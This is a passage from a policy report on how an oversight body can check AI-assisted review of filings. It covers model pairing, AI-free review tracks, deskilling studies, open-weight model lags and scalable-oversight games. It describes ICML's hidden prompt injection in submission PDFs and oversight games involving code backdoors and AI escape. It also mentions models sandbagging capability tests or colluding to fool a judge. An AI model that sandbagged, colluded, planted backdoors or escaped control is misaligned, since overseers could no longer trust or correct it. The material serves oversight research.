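The regulator should choose its pair of models by testing candidates on its own past filings, including filings from the vendors themselves. It should not judge pairs by disagreement alone, because a model that makes many errors will often disagree with any other model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. At average miss rates of 11% for the leading models and 34% for the small one, two leading models would both be wrong on 5.3% of items and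 would disagree on 11%. The mixed pair would both be wrong on 4.8% but would disagree on 35%. Using the mixed pair would therefore reduce shared misses by half a percentage point and triple the number of items referred to staff.

The test set need not be huge, but it must contain enough faults. The methods in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for handling shared errors use about 100 trusted cases. If a regulator tested two models on 100 filings with known faults, and both tended to miss the same 5% of filings, it would see about five shared misses. That is enough to tell a pair that shares many errors from a nearly independent one, but not to rank two similar pairs. The regulator would have to repeat the test whenever a vendor replaced its model.

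The second model should receive the filing itself and never the first model's summary. A summary can omit the incident and still be accurate in every sentence, so a model that checks only the summary will find no error. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a method that takes less computation, in which the second model measures how surprising the first one's answer is. This may help catch confident false statements, but an incomplete summary would probably look unsurprising.

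Staff should also make their own judgments before seeing the models' output. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments, a person labelled 40 comments, then saw the labels from all four models and could revise their own.

When models disagree about a filing, staff should review it rather than settle it by a vote, because voting in the Colombian results discarded correct answers that a reader could have considered. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three vendors' models labelled 825 utterances, and accuracy fell as they disagreed more. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), however, 13 models disagreed most about texts that also divided people, so some referrals would concern ambiguous wording rather than model error. A regulator may want to query such wording anyway. Staff should also read a random sample of the filings on which the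 models agree, because Kohli's unanimous panel was often wrong.

The regulator should add a fixed rule where one can do part of the job, as Ghanem and Al-Bander require for their top substrate grade. A simple program could list every line containing words such as "incident", "injury" or "outage" and recalculate the totals in each table. It would have found the line on page 60 if the company had used one of the listed words. A company that learned the list could avoid those words, so the regulator should keep it private and change it periodically.

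### The cost for the invented regulator

Running the second model would probably be cheap. If each of the 10,000 filings has 100 pages of 500 words, the model reads 500 million words a year, or roughly 670 million tokens (the word fragments vendors charge for). At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, reading them would cost about $6,700. Staff time costs much more. The estimates below use disagreement rates from the benchmarks and assume that a staff member works 1,600 hours a year.

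| Models reading each filing | Filings on which they disagree | Staff-years at 1 hour each | Staff-years at 3 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models from different vendors | 1,100 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| One leading model and one small open-weight model | 3,500 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Kohli's panel of nine (any disagreement) | 6,800 | 4.3 | 12.8 |

The regulator would also have to build the test set. If two people each spent three hours per filing on 200 filings, that would take 0.75 staff-years. Reading 400 filings on which the models agree would take another 0.75, and the second contract and the rule-based program might take 0.5. With two leading models, the total is about three to four of the regulator's 200 staff, or up to 2%. The second contract would also leave the regulator with a working tool if one vendor withdrew.

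Suppose 100 of the 10,000 filings contain a serious fault. At the benchmark rates, one leading model would miss 11 of them, while two leading models would both miss about five of the same faults. The extra work would therefore uncover around six more serious faults a year, if staff resolved each disagreement correctly.

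## Experiments: review done without AI and the ability to work by hand

If two models from different vendors both miss an incident reported on page 60 of a filing, their agreement gives staff no reason to open it. Someone who read the filing without AI might notice the incident. Oversight bodies should keep some staff working without AI both to catch mistakes that models share and to preserve the ability to work by hand. The designs for these two purposes are easy to confuse.

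An AI-free track is a share of cases that people review from start to finish without AI assistance. An oversight body can compare these reviews with its AI-assisted ones to learn what AI users tend to miss. Manual fallback is the practised ability to carry on essential work when AI tools are distrusted or unavailable, for example because a vendor has withdrawn its service.

An oversight body can get a good comparison between review with and without AI while failing to keep its staff in practice at working by hand, or the reverse. Suppose the invented regulator assigns five of its 200 staff to its AI-free track. It gets a good comparison, but the other 195 get no practice. If it instead switches off its AI tools for one week every quarter, everyone practises, but the regulator learns little about what assisted review misses, because nobody reads the same filings both ways.

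### Three ways to keep AI out of a judgment

The cleanest comparison uses a random sample of filings, which staff re-read without seeing the AI's summary, its suggested priority or the decision a colleague reached with its help. The regulator should draw the sample itself from all 10,000 filings, including those the model ranked as unimportant, because a sample picked by the vendor's software could leave out filings that matter.

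The regulator can also ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls this a two-step workflow, as opposed to a one-step workflow, which shows the advice immediately. If the regulator keeps both answers, it can see how often the AI changed reviewers' minds and whether those changes were improvements.

Finally, the regulator can reserve some categories of cases for people, starting with every filing from the company that makes its model. If that company files 20 documents a year and each takes three hours to read, this adds up to 60 hours a year. Reviewing these filings by hand prevents the model from favouring its maker, but the regulator can't tell whether the model would have done so, because there is no AI-assisted review for comparison.

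Re-reading decided cases can turn up many errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 188 debt collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgment, which usually means that the creditor won because the defendant never responded. Three trained law students separately checked each case against seven legal requirements, and the study used the majority view. They found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of cases, awards that the court should have reduced in 10%, and problems that needed correcting before judgment in 32%. The students spent 14 minutes on a case, compared with about four minutes for the court's attorneys.

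The students sometimes disagreed, particularly about whether the evidence supported the size of the debt, so a blind reader's verdict should not be treated as the correct answer when grading the AI. When that verdict conflicts with the assisted review, a third person should decide without knowing which process produced which verdict.

### How readily people follow machine advice

An AI-free track matters most if people rely too much on the model output they see, and judges often don't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. The first randomised trial of such a score in a working court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases decided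 without it. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score appeared to fall over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, though nearly all of it comes from a few tools in the United States.

Overruling the score did not always help. In a study of 62 judges described in the review, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses predicted little.

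Experiments with other kinds of advice are less reassuring. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as the AI's rather than a person's. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people corrected fewer AI errors when they had to type in the right value. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A regulator should expect few disputes if its software accepts a summary with one click but requires a written reason for disputing it.

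Worledge and colleagues also tested their own AI assistant, built for court staff. They gave 66 law students 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case, and only some of the students had the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Aided students caught 9 of the 11 most serious defects and unaided students caught 8 of 11, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

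These results are consistent if the form of the advice matters. A judge who gets a risk score still has the file, so she can discount the score. A summary replaces the file, and a reader cannot correct an omission she doesn't know about. The Los Angeles assistant answered a fixed question about each requirement, quoted the passages it relied on, and visibly flagged any requirement for which it found too little evidence.

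The hypothetical regulator could copy this by asking its model "Does this filing report an incident, and on which page?" instead of asking for a summary. A reviewer could quickly check a "yes", but a wrong "no" would look the same as a correct one, so the regulator would need people to read some of the filings marked "no" in full.

### Showing the advice later

People who decide on an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In experiments that simulated criminal trials, participants judged defendants less accurately when a supposed AI system gave them wrong advice, and their accuracy fell further when the advice came before their own judgment. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* cites a large study by Green and Chen in which a two-step workflow improved the joint performance of people and AI, but it describes the overall effect of the choice of workflow as unclear.

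The two-step workflow saves much less time than AI otherwise could, because the reviewer must finish the work before seeing any help. It therefore suits decisions with serious consequences, or a sample of ordinary ones. The regulator's software should lock the first answer. Otherwise reviewers under pressure could enter a placeholder, read the AI's view and then replace the placeholder with a judgment influenced by it.

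### How many filings to re-read

Suppose 5% of filings contain a violation and assisted review misses 10% of those. If the regulator blindly re-reads $n$ filings, it will see about $0.05n$ violations. The chance that assisted review missed none of them is

$$(1-0.10)^{0.05n}.$$

For 500 filings this is $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%. For 100 filings it is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so a small sample will more often than not suggest that nothing is wrong. (The formula treats the number of violations in the sample as fixed. Letting it vary raises the two figures to 8% and 61%.)

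The last column of the table gives the highest miss rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time. A clean sample would therefore be evidence that the true miss rate is no higher than that.

| Filings re-read | Violations in the sample | Chance that assisted review missed none of them | Highest miss rate that a clean sample leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 59% | 45% |
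| 200 | 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 500 | 25 | 7% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 6% |

If the regulator re-reads 100 filings and finds no missed violations, its assisted reviewers could still be missing almost half of all violations. Even re-reading 500 filings will not measure the miss rate precisely. On average, those filings contain 2.5 missed violations if the miss rate is 10% and 1.25 if it is 5%, and chance can easily hide that difference.

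The table's figures also depend on blind readers finding every violation. If they find only 8 in 11, as the unaided law students did with the most serious defects, the chance that 500 re-reviews turn up no missed violation rises from 7% to about 15%. It would rise further if blind readers also struggled with the filings where assisted reviewers missed violations.

The regulator can use a method from wildlife surveys to estimate how many violations both reviews missed. Suppose assisted review finds 22 violations in the sample, blind review finds 18, and 16 are on both lists. Together they found 24. If the two reviews were independent, the estimated total would be $22\times18/16$, or about 25, so both missed about one. If both reviews tend to miss the same violations, the true total is higher.

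Random re-reading works badly for finding rare faults. In the earlier example, one leading model missed 11 serious faults among the 10,000 filings. A random sample of 500 filings would have a 57% chance of including none of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the regulator would need to re-read about 2,400 filings. At three hours each, that would take 4.5 staff-years.

It makes more sense for the regulator to check filings that are likely to have serious faults, such as those from companies with past violations or complaints from customers and employees, provided that the AI did not choose them. If 10% of these filings had a serious fault, 500 of them would contain about 50, and the chance that the model missed none would fall below 1%. The miss rate would apply only to such filings, so the regulator would still need the random sample for the rest. It can also plant test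 cases with known faults, or pool several years of results if its tools have not changed much.

### A conference that checked for covert AI use

A regulator learns nothing from an AI-free track if its reviewers secretly use AI, and many of them may already use it at work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a random-sample survey of US federal judges in which more than 60% of the 112 respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work.

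The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large academic conference, ran an AI-free track for its 2026 peer review and checked compliance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies, one that banned language models and one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine.

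The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any language model given the file to include two particular phrases in the review. A human reader would not see it. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person checked every flagged review, partly to make sure that the reviewer was not just pointing out the hidden text.

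The organisers found 795 reviews, by 506 people, that broke the ban. They deleted the reviews, and 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews lost their place in the pool. Each ICML paper needed a nominated reviewer, and the organisers could reject the papers of reviewers who failed in their duties. They rejected 497 papers on these grounds.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews under both policies, so the rate among reviewers who had agreed to the ban must have been higher. The count is also probably too low, because the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period and, according to Agarwal and colleagues, may catch only the most careless users, who paste in the PDF and copy out the result. It would not catch someone who typed a question about the paper into a chatbot. It may also stop working as developers train their models to ignore instructions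 hidden in documents.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another AI conference, allowed reviewers to use language models in 2026 if they disclosed it, according to the organisers. A disclosure rule is easier for reviewers to accept than a ban, but it would not give a regulator an unbiased comparison of reviews done with and without AI. ICML's two groups would not provide one either, because reviewers chose which group to join, and any difference in quality could come from the kind of person who prefers to work without AI.

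A regulator has more control over its staff than a conference has over volunteers. It can assign reviewers at random and give them computers without an AI assistant or access to public chatbots. It can also put hidden phrases in the copies of filings it hands out. Staff could still use their phones, and those who fear a bad score have a reason to cheat, so the regulator should tell them that the exercise tests the AI tools and that their own results won't count against them.

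### Whether skill fades

An AI-free track and manual fallback both depend on staff who can still do the work unaided. The best-known evidence that AI weakens this ability comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to point out polyps during colonoscopies. The equipment switched the AI on or off by date, so compliance did not depend on the doctors.

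The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

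The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier or seen different kinds of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

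A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between the first and last disappeared after adjustment. An editorial on a further study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls that study's results reassuring.

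The Norwegian trial does not rule out a decline, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, much as staff would if they took turns on an AI-free track. The Norwegian doctors lost the tool altogether, as staff would in an outage.

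If using AI weakens reviewers' unaided work, comparing AI-assisted work with an AI-free track will make the AI look better than it is. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had the AI tool. After it arrived, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. The later figures alone would suggest that AI helped, although both were lower than the original rate. An oversight body should therefore measure its staff's unaided performance before it adopts a tool, and keep a few reviewers who never use it.

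Expecting help may also make people less careful. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. This is a reason to prefer blind re-reviews for measurement, since reviewers in the two-step workflow know that the AI's answer is coming and may read less closely.

Aviation has dealt with the problem for longer. Fortune's (2025) report on the Polish study mentions earlier evidence that aviation professionals relied too much on automation at the expense of safety. US rules require airline pilots to practise flying departures and arrivals by hand in scheduled simulator sessions. Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration has also urged airlines to promote flying by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

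Staff at the invented regulator could get everyday practice from the re-reviews. If 40 people shared the 500 filings, each would read 12 or 13 a year without AI. Nobody has tested whether that is enough to keep the skill. The regulator would also need a yearly drill in running the whole process without software that sorts and prioritises, because that is different from reading one filing carefully.

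The drill should show how many people the regulator would need during an AI outage. At three hours each, reading all 10,000 filings a year would take 30,000 hours, or about 19 full-time readers for as long as the outage lasted. The regulator could probably spare 19 of its 200 staff for a month. If it had cut its reviewing team to ten because AI made them faster, it would have to decide in advance which filings could wait.

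### Cost, delay and unequal treatment

Re-reading 500 filings once would take 1,500 hours, or just under one staff-year. A second blind reader would double that, and settling disagreements would add a little more. The whole programme would take about 1% of the regulator's staff time, which is less than the estimate for a second vendor's model. The time needed grows quickly where each case takes days instead of hours, as it would for a public auditor, and a body with ten staff might manage only a handful of re-reviews. Small bodies could pool their results if they use the same tools on similar documents.

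Delay is a stronger objection for courts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a randomised trial of 1,559 judges in Pakistan and said that AI helped judges clear backlogs. The country had 2.26 million cases pending at the end of 2024. Holding some cases back for slower review in such a system would make people wait longer. Reviewing cases again after the decision avoids this, because the original decision goes out on time. The regulator should still re-read filings within weeks, or it will learn about the incident on page 60 too late to act on it.

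If AI improves accuracy, as it did for the law students in Los Angeles, people whose cases are reviewed only without it get a worse check than others. An oversight body can avoid this by giving every case its normal assisted review and adding a blind review for those in the sample. For categories reserved for people, it can run the AI after the reviewer has recorded a decision and have a colleague look at any conflict. Companies in the sample then face closer scrutiny than the rest, but random selection gives every company the same chance of being chosen. Reading every filing from the AI vendor singles out one company, but the regulator can defend that by applying the same rule to any supplier whose model it uses.

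## Measurements: do overseers need frontier AI to oversee frontier AI?

How strong an oversight body's AI has to be depends on what the body is checking. People can re-read filings without AI, but nobody can read a billion rows of trading data a day, and few people would spot a weakness that a strong AI model had hidden in a computer program. The strength needed affects the body's independence because developers keep most of the strongest models on their own servers. A body that needs frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, therefore has to rely on one of a few vendors, while a body that can manage with a somewhat weaker model can download one and run it itself.

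### The case for equal tools

*AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is Sheldon Mills's study, requested by the FCA's board, of how AI could change the sector by 2030 and beyond. Mills, an executive director, expects AI to make fraud and cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to spot. He concludes that firms and regulators will need "many of the same AI capabilities" as the attackers.

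Mills also worries about faults that no single firm can see. If a vendor updates a model that fifty banks use, each bank may notice only a change in its results too small to act on, but someone who could compare all fifty would see the pattern. He therefore recommends an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents sort firms' submissions, test their evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and monitor outcomes across firms in near real time.

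He recommends giving agents no more autonomy than the "approver" level, where an agent prepares an action and a person authorises it. He advises against the "observer" level, where agents act continuously and people only monitor the results. Even an approver sees only the cases that the agent selects.

The FCA has begun to act on similar ideas. Its chief executive argued in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation. The National Law Review reports that the FCA is building a "market first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions. The FCA is also building tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms, which come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028.

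These plans mostly address a shortage of staff time. If the FCA spent one working day a year on each of the 60,000 firms, it would need about 300 full-time supervisors. Software that read the firms' returns and flagged unusual ones would save much of that work, and last year's model might do it well enough. The argument for equal tools is stronger for fraud and cyberattacks, because fraudsters and attackers change their methods to get past whatever the regulator uses.

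Greater use of AI could also make the FCA more dependent on its suppliers. Mills wants the FCA's own use of AI to meet the standards it sets for firms. According to the National Law Review, the FCA expects firms to plan for failure, keep fallback options and understand their reliance on any single AI model. If the first responder ran on one vendor's model without a substitute, the FCA would not meet those expectations.

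### The case that checking is easier

Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. For example, a reviewer told that page 60 mentions an incident can confirm it in a minute. AI research offers some support for this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have improved strong language models with feedback from small, specialised models that check their work.

Legal powers can matter more than either side's software. An inspector who can enter a factory, question staff and demand the original records will learn things that no model could find in the company's filings. Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations support this, since better records raised worst-case protection when a better checker alone did not. Mills partly agrees, writing that his supervisory model depends "less on technology alone" than on how supervision adapts. He suggests that the FCA ask the government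 for stronger powers, including over critical outside suppliers.

However, a checker has to know that there is something to check. An inspector with full powers still has to decide which of 9,000 firms to visit. Checking is easiest when the reviewer can compare a specific claim with something the checked party doesn't control, and much harder when that party is hiding the fault and controls all the evidence.

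### How far behind open-weight models are

An oversight body that wants to run its own model needs an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined results from many tests into one index and compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

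Epoch AI calculated the four-month lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method counts an approximate tie as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

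The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it.

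AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. The trend is less clear in later figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months on a cyber index in October 2026.

| Test | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, counting approximate ties | May 2026 | 4 months |
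| Epoch AI's general index, requiring a higher score | May 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much to establish a trend. AISI cautions that its results don't measure other capabilities, and that they don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

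The true gap may be wider than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. But it adds that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

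### What a lag in months means for a regulator

The invented regulator can use the lag to estimate how capable a model it could run without depending on a vendor. If a closed model from early 2026 could read its filings well enough, an open-weight model from later in the year probably could too, provided the regulator has machines large enough to run it. A regulator that can run only a small model will be further behind.

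The regulator's own delays may matter more than the lag between open-weight and closed models. If it took a year to test and approve each new model, it would be using closed models 12 months after their release, or open-weight models 16 to 19 months behind the frontier. If it cut approval to three months, the open-weight models would be only 7 to 10 months behind, closer to the frontier than the closed models were under the slower process.

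A lag in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Neither measure shows how many incidents a model would miss in 10,000 filings. The regulator can learn that only by testing the model on filings with known faults.

The right comparison also depends on whom the regulator is checking. The small firms that the FCA's agent will supervise probably use models that anyone can buy. If a criminal relies on open-weight models, the regulator can download the same ones, though they are already powerful. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. An AI developer, however, may have unreleased models stronger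 than any in the comparison, so the measured gap could badly understate the problem for a body that oversees frontier developers.

### Experiments with weaker overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how much a gap in ability matters. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They rated each model separately in the two roles, using Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

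$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9% of the time against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between answers. In most of the games, at least one side's rating rose with general ability, but the rate varied widely.

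A large gap in ability can be split into smaller ones. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose one point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two are equally able. Against a model with 400 more points of general ability, the advantage disappears and a single check succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each check succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. A chain of four steps succeeds only 52% of the time, because each step is another chance to fail. If the overseer starts with no advantage, a single check succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two steps succeeds 6% of the time.

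Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to calculate the best chain for a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five players find a hidden opponent among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
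| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | Attackers improve quickly, overseers barely | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improve, the AI stays about the same | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further for larger gaps. Only the overseer gains from greater ability in Wargames and Debate, yet the success rate is 9.4% in Wargames and 51.7% in Debate. Under the researchers' model, part of this difference has to come from how far the rules favour the overseer at the start. An oversight body can change the rules in its favour, for example by requiring companies to keep records in a form that is hard to falsify, or to explain their reasoning step by step. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites research by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of a mathematical solution worked much better than feedback on the final answer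 alone.

The games are a rough guide at best. The figures for a 400-point gap come from fitted lines, and the researchers did not run the chains. Their backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, and an AI that can role-play an escape may be bad at carrying one out. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they hid malicious functions better. The debate results also depend on the two debaters opposing each other, but capable models might cooperate to fool the judge.

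The size of the gap also mattered in other experiments. *The Oversight Game* reports that in research from 2024, weak language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap was too large. Engels and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which judges became more accurate after interacting with a stronger model. Nobody has established how many months of lag correspond to 400 points, so a regulator cannot use these results to determine whether an open-weight model is close enough to the frontier.

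### Which oversight tasks need the strongest models

**Reading filings** rarely needs frontier AI. The model has to find passages, which staff can check against the filing. A stronger model will probably overlook less, but a few months of progress will probably matter less than testing the model and re-reading a sample of filings by hand. A strong model becomes more necessary if companies use one to word bad news so that weaker models miss it.

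**Spotting market abuse** depends first on data. The FCA handles about a billion rows a day from many firms, which gives it a view of the market that no single trader has. Reading all of it with a large language model would cost $500,000 a day, assuming 50 tokens per row and the earlier price of $10 per million tokens. That would be wasteful, since ordinary statistical software can pick out unusual trades for a language model or a person to examine. The CMA already uses its own Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool to scan public tenders for patterns that suggest a cartel, according to the National Law Review.

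Traders who want to manipulate a market will adapt, though. A trader with a capable AI agent could split an abusive order into hundreds that look normal. If the regulator's software were much weaker, the trader could keep changing tactics faster than the regulator could recognise them. An equally capable model would help the regulator, which could use it to invent new forms of manipulation and test whether its software catches them, without having to run the model on every trade.

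**Testing a model for dangerous abilities** requires access to that model, because tests of last year's model can't show how well a new one hacks. The tester doesn't need an equally capable model of its own, however, because a much simpler program can score a well-designed test. In AISI's simulated network, for example, the program only has to count the attack steps completed. The computing is also affordable for many public bodies. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. The main expense is the experts who build the network.

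A poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. AISI says its results probably understate the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it did not tune its setup to get their best performance. A tester with only a few days might understate a model's abilities by much more. A model that deliberately performed badly would distort the results even more, and a simple count of attack steps would not reveal this.

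**Judging a legal argument** falls somewhere in between. A clerk can check whether a cited case exists and says what a lawyer claims, but deciding whether the argument is persuasive takes judgement, and a weaker reader might be misled. Courts, unlike most regulators, are protected by an opposing side that has a reason to expose the flaw, as in the debate game. They lose that protection when the other side doesn't appear, as in the Los Angeles debt cases, or can't afford comparable help.

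Goel and colleagues found that models are more lenient when they assess the work of similar models. If law firms draft their arguments with a leading model, a court that assesses them with the same model may therefore be more easily persuaded than one that uses a weaker but different model. Judges could reduce this risk by using AI to check citations and list the points in dispute, and weighing the arguments themselves.

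### Access without ownership

Testing frontier models most clearly requires the developer's cooperation. Government institutes still have some freedom, especially with open-weight models, which they can download and test without the developer's permission. AISI and CAISI both published results for GLM-5.2. Testers can buy access to a closed model after its release, but earlier access depends on the developer unless a law requires it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a new White House framework for reviewing cyber risk is voluntary and covers certain closed frontier models, but reportedly no open ones so far.

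Some outside evaluators now work inside the laboratories. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, to examine models before release (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. An embedded evaluator could see internal tests and logs that would otherwise never reach a regulator, and could raise a problem while the developer still had time to fix it.

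Kalkar and colleagues explain that outside evaluation usually happens because a developer agrees to it or pays for it, and that developers have limited what evaluators can see and how much time they have. Disputes over publishing findings have already arisen under the new arrangements. An evaluator who needs the developer's consent to publish may know about a serious fault and be unable to warn anyone outside the company.

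On the scales that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, an evaluator whom the developer hires and pays would get a 2 for principal independence. If the evaluator relies on logs that the developer controls, the evidence grade is 1, and the overall grade can be no higher than 1. More access would not raise that grade unless someone else could confirm that the logs were complete and unaltered.

Lawmakers in the United States have begun to set some of the terms themselves. The main proposal is for independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues compare several laws:

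- California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency can approve verification organisations, but it doesn't require AI companies to use them.
- Connecticut started a pilot in which the state can choose up to five such organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards.
- Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits of their assessments of catastrophic risk from 2028.
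- A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

The Illinois law comes closest to giving an overseer access that a company can't refuse. The law's value will depend on what auditors can see and publish. Kalkar and colleagues add that a finding should apply only to the version and use the evaluator tested, since a later update could change the result. If a developer updates its model every few months, an annual audit could be out of date for most of the year.

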